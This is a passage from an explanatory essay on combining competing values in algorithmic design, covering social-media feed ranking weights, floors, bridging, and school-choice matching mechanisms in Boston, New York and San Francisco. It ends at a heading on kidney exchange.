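X also adjusts the score after adding it up. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so if the viewer followed B's author but not A's, A's score would fall to 0.145 and B would rank first. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps 43.75%. X lifts a few little-seen posts by small accounts to around position 15 or 16. These rules promote variety and new creators, goals that no weight on a viewer's response could capture.

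Publishing the weights exposes them to criticism, but outsiders still have to trust that X uses them. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes. They also found 13 places where the code X released in 2025 relied on models, lists or settings missing from the release.

### Options that no weights will choose

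A weighted sum assumes that values trade against each other at a fixed rate. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5, a ten-point rise in the probability of a like always offsets a one-point fall in the probability of a reply, however few replies the post is likely to get. Conversely, Li and Gao prove that any smooth scoring rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts exactly as some weighted sum would.

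This excludes some sensible choices. Suppose a news app has one slot to fill, and its designer scores three items on how much the reader would enjoy each one and how much the reader would learn from it.

| | Enjoyment | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 10 | 0 |
| Council report | 0 | 10 |
| Explainer | 4 | 4 |

The clip, the council report and the explainer are all Pareto-efficient, because switching from any one to another loses some enjoyment or some learning. If a unit of learning is worth r units of enjoyment, the clip scores 10, the council report 10r and the explainer 4 + 4r. The explainer beats the clip only if r is above 1.5, and beats the council report only if r is below about 0.67. No value of r meets both conditions, so no weighted sum of enjoyment and learning can put the explainer first.

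An app with many slots could show the clip half the time and the council report half the time. The reader would then get an average of 5 for each value, which is better than the explainer on both. But the weighted sum won't reliably produce that mix either. It fills every slot with clips when r is slightly below 1 and with council reports when r is slightly above 1. Averaging also doesn't help when a reader opens the app only once or a decision is made only once.

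### Minimum requirements

A designer who wants the explainer to be shown can set a minimum learning score of 4, then rank the items that meet it by how much the reader will enjoy them. This rules out the clip, and the explainer is the more enjoyable of the other two. Platforms already use this kind of rule when they remove spam or threats before ranking.

Li and Gao tested a softened floor, which scales down a post's score when the model predicts few replies and quotes, so that likes and reposts alone can't give it a high score. They rebuilt Twitter's 2023 algorithm and fitted a simulation to about 40 million tweets from the 2024 American election, labelling some by whether they linked to reliable or unreliable news sites. They also tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three-quarters gave unreliable sources more exposure relative to reliable ones than the original weights did, and only 1% achieved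 at least half the softened floor's improvement. At the highest setting they describe, the floor cut unreliable sources' share of exposure by about 8%, and reliable sources as a group lost no exposure.

The rule never uses the labels. It works because tweets from unreliable sites get fewer replies for the same total engagement, so it also lowers the scores of many good posts. The floor at least halved the scores of 63% of the unreliable tweets and 47% of the reliable ones. It would probably also lower the score of post B, which people like and share without discussing. The simulation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, but real authors who learned of the rule would start asking for replies.

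Setting a floor for one value can still mean trading it against another. Suppose an app shows twenty posts and its designer requires at least four to be news. News displaces more entertaining posts, and with n news posts the reader's enjoyment is 100 − n². The floor therefore limits enjoyment to at most 84, compared with 100 when there is no news.

| News posts | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 91 | 84 | 75 |

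The fourth news post reduces the reader's enjoyment by 7 units, and a fifth would reduce it by 9. A designer who sets the floor at four accepts the first loss but not the second. A weighted sum that gave each news post 8 points would produce the same feed. Economists call this figure the floor's shadow price, which is roughly how much of the main objective the system loses when the requirement becomes slightly stricter. A designer who works it out may find that her system gives up far more enjoyment for news than she would have agreed to, or far less.

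A floor and a weight behave differently when conditions change. If the news is dull one day, enjoyment with n news posts might be 100 − 2n². The floor still delivers four news posts, at a shadow price of about 16, while a weight of 8 would cut them to two. A floor is therefore better when the amount matters, such as when people need a minimum of election coverage, and a weight is better when the main worry is losing too much enjoyment. With several floors, on some days there may be no feed that satisfies them all, so someone has to decide in advance which to relax.

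In the one-slot example, the floor has no single shadow price, or fixed rate for trading enjoyment against learning. Choosing the explainer over the clip gives up 6 units of enjoyment for 4 of learning, while choosing it over the council report gives up 6 units of learning to keep 4 of enjoyment. These choices are consistent if learning something matters much more than learning a lot, but a fixed rate can't express that preference.

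### Putting one value strictly first

A designer could instead rank by one value and use the others only to break ties. This suits cases where one consideration seems to outrank another completely. New York's school priority groups work this way, since a child in group 1 always ranks above a child in group 2, whatever their random numbers.

Putting one value strictly first works badly when the ranking relies on predictions. Two posts almost never have exactly the same predicted probability of a report, so if a feed put safety strictly first, other values would rarely affect the ranking. Post B would rank above post A if its predicted probability of a report were just 0.0005 lower, even if the viewer would find A far more valuable.

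Ignoring small differences can make a ranking circular, with post A above B, B above C, and C above A. This can happen when the designer treats two posts as equally safe if their report probabilities differ by less than 0.001, and then prefers the more enjoyable one.

| | Report probability | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.0000 | 1 |
| Joke | 0.0008 | 2 |
| Rant | 0.0016 | 3 |

The rule ranks the joke above the recipe and the rant above the joke, because each pair counts as equally safe. But it ranks the recipe above the rant, because the gap in safety between them is too big to ignore, so no order of the three satisfies the rule. Fixed bands, such as "below 0.001" and "everything else", remove this cycle, but they treat 0.0009 and 0.0011 as completely different.

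### Between the sum and the worst-off

A designer can also combine values with the power rule from the example of the two videos and three viewers, which raises each value to a power p before adding. The explainer ranks above the clip and the council report when p is below about 0.76. As p falls towards zero, the ranking approaches the one given by the Nash product, which multiplies the values. Under the Nash product, the clip and the council report score 0, and the explainer scores 16.

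The mathematician John Nash derived this rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, where each party's number is its gain over having no agreement. Under the product, doubling one party's gain offsets halving another's. The designer therefore doesn't need to know whether one viewer's 4 means the same as another's. For the three viewers, video Y wins by 64 to 0, and it would win by 128 to 0 if we doubled viewer 3's numbers.

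The zero point, however, now matters a great deal. If we add 10 to viewer 3's numbers, X wins by 490 to 224. The plain sum had the reverse problem, because doubling those numbers changed its winner and adding 10 did not. With the Nash product, the designer avoids one difficult comparison but must decide what counts as getting nothing. That decision is fairly natural in a negotiation, where the parties can walk away, and less so when the value is how much someone learns from a news feed. An item that scores zero on one value also ranks no higher than an item that scores zero on all of them. Harms scored as negative numbers are a problem too, because two of them multiply to give a positive number.

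### Bridging

The same rules can combine the approval of different groups. Bridging ranks content higher when people from opposed groups both approve of it. Suppose 80% of readers are on the left and 20% are on the right. A partisan joke pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while a road closure notice pleases 45% of each.

| | Partisan joke | Road notice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all readers | 0.74 | 0.45 |
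| Average of the two groups | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Product of the two groups | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Lower of the two groups | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Even when the two groups have equal weight, an item that the left likes enough can outrank the notice despite the right's dislike of it. Ranking by the product or the minimum of the groups' scores limits how much one group's enthusiasm can offset the other's dislike, much as a floor on replies stops likes from replacing them.

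X's Community Notes attaches readers' corrections to posts. It infers people's viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, so nobody has to state a party. Its model attributes part of each rating to how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and X shows a note only if enough approval remains after subtracting that part.

Experiments can test whether bridging makes people less hostile, but the rule itself involves moral choices. It treats groups as equals even when one has four times as many members, so twenty people can hold back a post that eighty want. Somebody also has to decide which division counts, since a feed that bridges left and right may ignore a conflict between landlords and tenants. People may also disapprove of a post because it is true. An accurate report of corruption in one party could score badly with that party's supporters, whereas hardly anyone objects to a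 road notice. Bridging makes more sense for choosing among civil contributions to a debate than for deciding which facts people should hear.

### Choosing the mix and letting the method find the weights

Editors may find it easier to say what a feed should contain than how many points a crime story deserves. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* describes a method called NAILS that starts from the mix. A model first predicts how likely each reader is to choose each article. The method then multiplies every article's probability by

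target share of its category ÷ current share of its category

and rescales the results so that each reader's probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that sport currently gets 50% of the predicted attention across all readers, news 40% and opinion 10%, and the editor wants 30%, 50% and 20%. Dividing each target by the current share gives multipliers of 0.6, 1.25 and 2. A devoted sports fan's own mix might go from 80% sport, 15% news and 5% opinion to about 63%, 24% and 13%. She still gets mostly sport, and a reader who already prefers news gets even more of it. The editor chooses the target shares, and the method calculates the rates at which one kind of article is traded for another. A separate setting, from 0 to 1, controls how much of the adjustment to apply.

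The rescaling moves the overall mix towards the target without matching it exactly. A test on past data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet compared readers' top ten articles under NAILS with those under an older method, which builds each reader's list to fit the target. The older method brought individual lists much closer to the target. For the audience as a whole, NAILS came closer when the target was the editors' own mix, and the older method came closer when the target was an equal share for each category. An editor therefore has to decide whether every reader should get a balanced mix or whether it is enough for the mix to be balanced across all readers.

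Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved the model's predictions of what people would click, so at least in this test the two aims didn't conflict. Equal shares generally made the predictions worse, and they are less neutral than they sound because they depend on how someone drew up the categories. Three of the nine categories in the results are consumption, income and private finance, so an equal split would give a third of the feed to money-related subjects. The "editorial" target came from counting the articles available for recommendation, so it reflects what the newspaper published, which may not be what its editors think people should read. Nobody has yet reported how readers respond to NAILS over time in a live feed.

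Other recent methods let the weights vary. The Pinterest system picks a new set for each request. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (2026) proposes that public broadcasters learn weights that depend on the situation, for aims such as representing minorities and supporting local productions. Varying the weights can suit a feed to its circumstances better than keeping them fixed, but somebody still has to choose the measure of success that the system learns from.

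### Values with no common scale

Some people object to any weighted score because it treats a reader's amusement, a stranger's safety and the public's knowledge as amounts of one thing. They think these values differ in kind, so no number could represent how much of one makes up for a loss of another. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

One argument for this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't always make it the better one. Suppose a viewer thinks that neither a documentary about prisons nor a recording of a concert is better than the other. If they were equally good, slightly clearer sound would make the concert better. But she may still think that neither is better. Scores can't reproduce this pattern, because if both programmes scored 7, the clearer concert would score more than 7 and win. Joseph Raz took such cases as a sign that the options are incommensurable.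 Ruth Chang holds that we can compare them, but that they are "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equal. A sceptic could reply that the viewer doesn't know which is better, and that clearer sound is too small a change to resolve her uncertainty.

Designers usually answer more practically that a feed must put something first, so ranking trades the values off even if nobody writes down a weight. Even an absolute ban involves a tradeoff if the platform can't detect violations with certainty. Suppose a site forbids threats and removes any post with at least a 10% chance of being one. Among posts right at that threshold, it removes nine harmless posts for each real threat. With a 50% threshold, it would remove one harmless post for each threat at the threshold. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a similar choice at X, which applies some of its broadest spam filters only to posts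 from strangers, because wrongly filtering a stranger's post harms the reader less than wrongly filtering a post from someone she chose to follow.

This answer shows that designers are responsible for the trade-off even if they refuse to state it, but not that there is a correct rate of exchange, since people often have to choose between things they can't measure against each other. The explainer also demonstrates that some consistent rankings don't correspond to any set of weights. And some complaints don't seem to weaken as the audience grows. A post that reveals the address of a woman in hiding doesn't become acceptable once enough viewers enjoy it. A prohibition expresses that better than any finite penalty, though somebody still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the software acts.

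For less serious conflicts, a designer can accept that reasonable people would choose different weights and check which rankings hold under all those weights. Suppose they would weight a reply anywhere from 2 to 8. At every weight in that range, post B scores higher than a post with a 0.05 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a reply and nothing else, so the designer can rank B above that post with some confidence. But post A scores higher than B only in the upper part of the range. The designer could alternate between A and B, or let readers decide how much argument they want in their feeds.

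## Setting goals for school assignment

Families applying for school places submit ranked lists, so the city doesn't have to infer their preferences from their behaviour. But it must decide which goals to put first when those lists conflict with each other and with its own priorities. Economists usually compare procedures on three goals. There should be no justified envy, meaning that no child is refused a school they prefer to their own while a child with lower priority there gets in. The result should be Pareto-efficient for students. The procedure should also be strategy-proof, so that no family gains by submitting a false list. No procedure can guarantee all three, because the first two can conflict.

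### Three procedures and three students

Suppose three schools have one seat each, and three students submit these lists:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | s2 | s1 | s3 |
| Student 2 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
| Student 3 | s1 | s2 | s3 |

At s1, student 1 has the highest priority, followed by student 3 and then student 2. At s2 the order is 2, 1, 3. The order at s3 makes no difference.

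In the first round of the Boston mechanism, which Boston used until 2005, each school's seats go to the students who listed it first, in order of priority, and those places are final. The next round offers any remaining seats to students who listed the school second, and so on. Here student 1 gets s2 in the first round, and student 3 gets s1 ahead of student 2, who has lower priority there. Student 2's second choice, s2, is now full, so student 2 ends up at s3 despite having the highest priority at s2.

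Deferred acceptance keeps every place provisional until the end:

1. Student 1 applies to s2, and students 2 and 3 apply to s1. Student 3 has higher priority there than student 2, who loses out.
2. Student 2 applies to s2 and displaces student 1.
3. Student 1 applies to s1 and displaces student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to s2, loses to student 2, and settles at s3.

Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. This always creates at least one loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and seats. In the example, one loop runs from student 1 to s2, to student 2, to s1 and back to student 1. Students 1 and 2 therefore get their first choices, and student 3 gets s3.

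| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Who has justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | s2 (1st choice) | s3 (3rd) | s1 (1st) | Student 2, at s2 |
| Deferred acceptance | s1 (2nd) | s2 (2nd) | s3 (3rd) | Nobody |
| Top trading cycles | s2 (1st) | s1 (1st) | s3 (3rd) | Student 3, at s1 |

Only the Boston mechanism rewards a student for misreporting her preferences. If student 2 had listed s2 first, her priority would have won her the seat there, giving her her second choice instead of her third. Under deferred acceptance she can list s1 first at no risk, because if s1 rejects her she can still displace a student with lower priority at s2.

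### Should student 3 be able to block a swap?

Deferred acceptance assigns students 1 and 2 to each other's first choice. If they swapped, both would gain and student 3 would still go to s3. But student 3 would then have justified envy, because student 2 would have a seat at s1 despite having lower priority there than student 3. Blocking the swap would prevent that envy but would not get student 3 a better school.

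Whether that complaint should count depends on why s1 ranks the students as it does. The example comes from *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009). In it, s1 has no reason to favour any of the three students, and a tie-break produces the order 1, 3, 2. Student 3 then ranks above student 2 only through luck in the tie-break, which hardly seems a good reason to deny two other children their first choices.

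Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006) that strict enforcement of priorities is more appealing when students earn them through exam results, as applicants to Turkish universities do. If student 3 outscored student 2, student 2's trade with somebody else does little to justify putting student 2 ahead.

Sibling priority is a harder case. Boston's superintendent, Thomas Payzant, said that such a priority arguably belongs to a particular child at a particular school and "should not be traded away". If student 1 has a brother at s1, her priority there exists so that they can attend school together. If she trades it for a place at s2, it no longer serves that purpose, and it benefits student 2, who has no sibling at either school. That is a fair reason to ban such trades. But without the trade, student 1 goes to a school she likes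 less, and student 3 still doesn't get in.

The city has its own reason to object to the swap if students 1 and 2 live beside the schools where they have priority. Swapping makes both students travel further, and the city may have to pay for the buses.

So far the swap has left student 3 no worse off, but swaps under top trading cycles can harm her. Suppose student 1 prefers s3 to s1, so that her true list is s2, s3, s1. Deferred acceptance now gives student 3 a seat at s1, her first choice. Top trading cycles still lets student 1 exchange her priority at s1, the school she wants least, for student 2's place at s2. Student 3 falls from her first choice to her third. Her complaint is much stronger here, because she has lost a seat that she would have had under deferred acceptance.

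A city might therefore want to run deferred acceptance and then allow only the swaps that hurt nobody, but students could create such swaps by misreporting their preferences. If student 1 submits her true list, she gets s3 and no harmless swap is available. If she falsely ranks s1 second, deferred acceptance gives her s1, which she can then swap for s2. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove more generally that no strategy-proof procedure can improve on deferred acceptance for some students without sometimes making others worse off.

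Boston had to choose between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. A community task force recommended top trading cycles after more than a year of meetings with families. In June 2005 the economists advising the city asked its school committee whether anyone would mind if two children traded priorities, and warned that a child with lower priority might then get in ahead of a third family's child. At first nobody seemed to mind. After some weeks of wider discussion, the city chose deferred acceptance.

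Recent work partly supports the officials' unease. Che and Tercieux (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles in Large Markets*, compare top trading cycles with a procedure that ignores priorities and lets students choose in random order. Nobody can have justified envy of a student who gets a seat at a school where she has the highest priority. But in their model, where preferences and priorities are random and each school has one seat, the share of students who get seats this way approaches zero as the market grows. Nearly all the others get in by trading a priority they hold at another school, so in the limit justified envy is as common as under the random-order procedure. Real schools have many seats, however, and Che and Tercieux note that top trading cycles respects priorities much better when the number of seats per school grows quickly.

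### The size of the conflict in New York

New York matches more than 90,000 students a year to high schools by deferred acceptance. To measure what the city gives up by using this method, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues simulated the match with 250 different lotteries, based on the roughly 79,000 ranked lists of schools that eighth-graders submitted for 2006–07.

About 1,500 students, or 1.9%, could have moved to a school they preferred without hurting anyone or violating any real priority. Only lottery numbers prevented these moves, as in the three-student example. The city gives up these gains to keep the procedure strategy-proof. Another 4,300 students, or 5.5%, could have gained if the city had also allowed swaps that create justified envy.

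Those swaps would have left about 34,900 students, 44% of the total, wanting a place at a school that had admitted somebody with a weaker claim. There would have been about eight such students for every student helped. The estimated gains also assume that families would submit the same lists under a procedure that rewarded false ones, so the real gains could be smaller. In Boston, the same two losses were negligible. No harmless swap in either city could help the students whom deferred acceptance had left without a school, who numbered about 5,600 in New York.

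More than 90% of the conflicts involved a type of programme that ranks applicants itself, so both the school and the student would have had a reason to get around the match. Schools had reportedly got around New York's old system. A deputy chancellor said that a school with room for 100 new students might declare only 40 places and fill the rest privately.

The city also had to decide how to run the lottery. Officials thought it fairer to draw a new number for each student at each programme, so that one bad draw wouldn't hurt a child's chances everywhere they applied. In the simulations for 2006–07, using one number per student for all programmes gave about 2,250 more students their first choice but left about 190 more without a place. New York chose the single number after seeing a similar gain in first choices in an earlier year's data.

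Similar rankings across schools can also create inequality between groups, even if each school treats the groups equally. Suppose every child has a 50% chance of qualifying at each of two schools. If the two decisions are independent, 25% of children qualify at neither. If both schools use the same test, so that a child who fails at one also fails at the other, 50% qualify at neither. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) shows that a group whose rankings are more similar across schools is more likely to go unmatched, other things being equal, although the similarity helps everyone else. A district that checks each school's admissions separately could find nothing wrong and still leave one group with far more unplaced children.

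### Which side makes the offers

If s1 were a hospital in the American doctors' match, with the same ranking of 1, 3, 2, a swap like the one between students 1 and 2 would replace the doctor it most wanted with the one it least wanted. In a stable matching, nobody has justified envy, no wanted place is empty and nobody has to accept a match they would refuse. Such a matching is Pareto-efficient when both sides' interests count, but can be inefficient when only the students' interests count. Leaving out the schools' interests makes sense in Boston, where the central administration sets the priorities and no school loses anything when one child takes another's place. It makes less sense to leave out the interests of a hospital that has interviewed its applicants and has to work with them.

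When both sides' preferences count, it also matters which side makes the offers. Suppose Dr Adams prefers City Hospital to Coast Hospital, and Dr Brown prefers Coast to City. City would rather have Brown, and Coast would rather have Adams. If the doctors apply, each gets their first choice. If the hospitals make the offers, City picks Brown, Coast picks Adams, and both doctors accept their second choice because no better offer arrives. Both matchings are stable, so requiring only stability doesn't settle which one to use.

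Letting the doctors apply also means that they can't gain by lying about their preferences. When the hospitals make the offers, Adams can do better by leaving Coast off his list. Coast then makes an offer to Brown, who prefers it to City and switches, and City makes an offer to Adams. No stable procedure is strategy-proof for a hospital that fills more than one post, even if the hospitals make the offers.

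The residency match now favours applicants. This is defensible because a hospital fills many posts and can absorb a slightly worse match, whereas a new doctor has only one job. But it is a judgement about whose interests matter more, and it can't be derived from stability alone. The three-student example has only one stable matching, so there is no choice between a stable matching that favours one side and one that favours the other.

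### Strategy-proofness as fairness

Boston's school guide once advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice." The West Zone Parents Group, a well-informed parents' group, gave the more precise advice that families who put a popular school first should put a safe one second. A popular second choice is wasted under the Boston mechanism because the families who listed that school first have already filled it.

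Many families understood this. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, 151 students listed the Lyndon elementary school first in 2001–02, when it had 50 places, and only 45 listed it second. When the economists asked officials whether every nearby family put the Lyndon first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority.

Other families did not understand how their rankings affected their chances. Of 15,135 students, 19% listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices. Of these 2,910 students, 782 got no school on their list, and 63 of them would have got one if they had deleted their second choice. That number is small, but it excludes other mistakes, such as ranking a safer school first and missing a preferred school that the student could have had.

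*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models a city where some families list their true preferences and others list schools strategically. It shows that honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice. In the example, student 2 has the highest priority at s2, but because she honestly lists s1 first, she loses the place at s2 to student 1. Strategic families do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, provided they settle on the outcome that suits them best. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the reform and instead asked the city to "give us more resources so that parents can make an informed choice".

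Payzant recommended the change, arguing that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field". The school committee adopted deferred acceptance in July 2005. The economists involved knew of no public body that had previously treated strategy-proofness as a matter of fairness.

The reform also gave the city better evidence. Under the old Boston mechanism, many families listed first a school they thought they could get, rather than the one they most wanted. Between 77% and 86% of students in the main entry grades got the school they listed first, and officials could present this as success, but the figure partly measured how well families had picked schools they could get into. When the economists ran the existing elementary school lists through all three procedures, the Boston mechanism gave 77.9% of students their stated first choice, top trading cycles 74.1% and deferred acceptance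 73.7%. A city that chose a procedure by this measure would have kept the Boston mechanism, even though it encouraged families to misreport their preferences.

There is a serious argument on the other side. A strategy-proof procedure can't use information about how strongly children want a school. Suppose three children have equal priority everywhere, and three schools with one seat each are worth this much to them:

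| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children 1 and 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Child 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

All three children rank the schools A, B, C. Deferred acceptance with a lottery gives each child a one-in-three chance of each school, worth 4 on average to children 1 and 2 and about 3.7 to child 3. Under the Boston mechanism, child 3 does best by listing B first and getting it for certain, which is worth 5. Children 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of A, which is also worth 5 on average, so all three expect to do better than under deferred acceptance.

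That only works if child 3's family predicts what the others will do. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a survey of 417 families who used a similar system in New Haven and often misjudged their chances. The researchers estimated that listing schools strategically would beat listing them honestly only if families made a third fewer errors at ninth grade and nearly two-thirds fewer at elementary school. They tried building an app to help families judge the odds, then concluded that a procedure built around honest listing made more sense. New Haven adopted one for 2019–20.

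A reform like Boston's doesn't benefit every honest family. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, find that when many students share the same priority, both honest and strategic students can be divided, with large numbers in each group preferring the Boston mechanism and large numbers preferring deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism, for example, an honest child who lists an overlooked school first may get in ahead of other honest children. The fairness argument is therefore strongest as a claim about treatment. A child's school shouldn't depend on whether her parents know how the software works, even if not knowing sometimes helps her.

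Some people misreport their preferences even in a strategy-proof match. In an experiment that Chicago Booth describes, 23% of medical students did so in a match modelled on the one they had just been through. A city that uses a strategy-proof match also has to persuade families that it is safe to rank schools in their true order of preference.

### What efficiency adjustments cannot repair

Some economists have tried to recover the gains that deferred acceptance misses. Their procedures start from its result and allow certain priority violations that help some students and hurt none. They are not fully strategy-proof, though some keep weaker versions of that property. Flanders has planned to use one of these procedures. Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) show how much such a reform would leave unchanged in *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix*.

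The main example has six students and six schools with one seat each. Deferred acceptance gives student 1 her first choice, student 2 his second, and so on down to student 6, who gets his last. Another assignment would give student 1 her second choice and everyone else their first. The average rank students give their assigned schools would improve from 3.5 to about 1.2. But student 1 would be worse off, so this would not be a Pareto improvement. The deferred acceptance assignment is Pareto-efficient, so an efficiency adjustment doesn't change it. Top trading cycles produces the same assignment.

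If we treat places on a list as a rough measure of welfare, the alternative is better by both the sum and the worst-off rule from the three-viewer example. Pareto efficiency gives student 1 a veto, however little she would lose. A city might still side with her because she has the highest priority at her first choice, but it would then be acting out of respect for priorities and couldn't claim that efficiency required it. Ortega and colleagues constructed this example to be as extreme as possible. With n schools, the average and the worst result can each be up to n/2 times as far down students' lists as the best achievable, and the example reaches that limit.

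Efficiency adjustments may also leave segregation unchanged. Suppose advantaged children have higher priority than marginalised children at every school. If a marginalised child gets a seat under deferred acceptance, no advantaged child prefers that seat to their own, since any who did would have applied for it and won. Marginalised children therefore have no seats that advantaged children would trade for. Ortega and colleagues prove that under any efficient adjustment that makes no child worse off, each school admits the same number of children from each group as before.

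In one of their examples, with eight students and four schools, three schools admit students from only one group, both before and after the adjustment. A different Pareto-efficient assignment would leave only one such school and place students slightly higher on their preference lists, at an average rank of 1.625 instead of 1.75, but it would create four priority violations instead of two.

The theorem depends on one group having lower priority everywhere, which isn't true in every city. San Francisco, for instance, gave children from neighbourhoods with low test scores higher priority than most other applicants. But where the assumption holds, a district that wants mixed schools has to change its priorities or set places aside. The economist Jacob Leshno argued more broadly to Chicago Booth that the debate over algorithms distracts from the choice of priorities, which has more effect on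 which schools a child can get into.

### The make-up of an intake

A reserve is a set of places for which members of a named group are considered first. It works simply enough when each child belongs to one group. Echenique and colleagues show what can go wrong when groups overlap, using a school with two seats, one reserved for low-income students and one for minority students. Four students apply, in this order of priority:

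| Applicant | Low-income | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes |

Suppose A can count towards only one reserve. If the school fills the low-income seat first, A takes it and the minority seat goes to D. If it fills the minority seat first, A takes that one and the low-income seat goes to C. Whether C or D gets a place therefore depends on the order in which the software processes the reserves, and a policy of "one seat for each group" doesn't specify that order.

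The school could count A towards both reserves. That leaves a free seat, which goes to B as the next in line. But if A withdraws, C and D fill the two reserves and B loses his place, even though he now has fewer competitors. That is hard to justify to B, and it can also disrupt a citywide match in which students apply and withdraw at each step.

Echenique and colleagues propose that the school first decide which groups of admitted students it prefers. The procedure finds the groups for which no available group is better, then goes down the priority list and admits each applicant who could still be part of one of them. If the school prefers A and C to every other pair, it admits A and C. If it considers A and B just as good and no pair better, it admits A and B, because B has higher priority than C.

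A school could also express its preference as points. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, a student in both groups gets 2 points, a minority student 1, a low-income student 0.5 and anyone else none. The school then adds up the points for each pair of students. A and D score 3, A and C score 2.5, and A and B score 2, so the school admits A and D whatever order the software uses.

The proposal requires the school to decide how much it values admitting a low-income student compared with a minority student, a decision that reserves let it avoid. Officials may not want to state this in public. But if they don't, a programmer's choice of processing order will determine the trade-off instead, much as a processing detail cancelled Boston's neighbourhood priority without officials realising it. The points also have the same problems as any weighted score, and some preferences over groups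 are too irregular for the method to work consistently.

### When families do not behave as the model assumes

San Francisco shows that a school assignment procedure can do well by its own measure without achieving what the city wanted. In 2011 the district adopted a variant of top trading cycles. Families could rank as many district schools as they liked, and priority went first to siblings, then to children from areas with the lowest test scores. The district's main stated aim was to reverse racial isolation and stop concentrating underserved students in the same schools. By 2018 segregation had increased, many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the school board voted to replace the system.

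In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) tried to find out why by interviewing 13 parents, reading 12 online discussions and analysing 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

| | Children with area priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Pupils meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

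The priority was a great success at satisfying preferences, but less so at giving children access to schools with good results. Children who had the priority joined schools with better results than those in their own neighbourhoods, where an average of 31.6% of pupils met the standard, but these results were still well below those of the schools other children joined.

The algorithm could only act on the lists it received, and those lists reflected what families could manage. One mother without a car explained that she couldn't drag a kindergartner with special needs uphill in the rain to a school that a district counsellor had suggested. A family may leave such a school off its list because it can't get there, even if it would accept the school if there were a bus. Families also differed in what they looked for and whom they asked, so their lists were divided by race and income before the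 software ran. Satisfying those lists more efficiently would tend to reproduce the division, a concern close to Hitzig's about the redesign in Boston.

Strategy-proofness did little to reassure parents. None of those interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and many thought it was mostly random, although it used a lottery only to break ties. One had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible and from others that she should list just two. Another said that visiting schools was like a full-time job.

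This evidence has limits. Every household that gave its details had at least one parent with a degree, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from low-income, Black and Hispanic families, the people the priority was mainly meant to help. They can't tell whether those families submitted shorter lists because they lacked time to research schools or because they expected to get their first choice, as 96% did. Segregation rose after 2011, but that doesn't prove the algorithm caused the rise. About three-quarters of the children with area priority enrolled outside the low-scoring areas, which a strict neighbourhood system would have prevented.

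Robertson and colleagues recommend giving families clearer information about schools and their chances of admission, and simpler ways to appeal. They also suggest that families could say how much they care about things such as distance or language programmes, instead of ranking dozens of schools. They doubt that any assignment algorithm could support a different idea of equity, in which the district puts better schools in underserved neighbourhoods.

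The district then worked on a replacement with Irene Lo and colleagues, who had advised it since 2019 on how to combine diversity, predictability and closeness to home. In a study whose results Roth (2026) quotes in *School choice in San Francisco*, they estimated families' preferences from past applications and simulated several policies. Restricting choice to zones and reserving places kept children near home and put fewer minority students in high-poverty schools, but gave families less choice. Citywide choice with reserves and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but made it harder for families to predict where their child would go. No policy was better than another on every goal. The board approved a zone-based policy in 2020.

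San Francisco's school district has since decided to end its elementary school lottery and guarantee children a place at a neighbourhood school from autumn 2028, according to Boehm (2026), in *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*. The board approved the plan by five votes to two in October 2026, although parents had shown more support for an alternative that kept more choice, according to Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*. Later that month, Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that many families also doubt the new system will work.

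A guaranteed place gives families the predictability they lacked. It also ties a child's school to where her parents can afford to live, in a city with a long history of segregated neighbourhoods. Staff have yet to draw the attendance boundaries, and whether schools become more segregated than they were under the lottery will depend heavily on where those boundaries fall.

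## Setting goals for organ allocation and refugee placement

A school district can check where a child lives or whether her brother attends a school, while an organ programme relies much more on predictions, such as how long a patient will live with a transplant and how long without one. Agencies that place refugees where they are likely to find work also rely on predictions. A badly chosen objective can do more harm here than in a school match, because a patient who misses one organ may not live long enough to be offered another.

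### Kidney exchange

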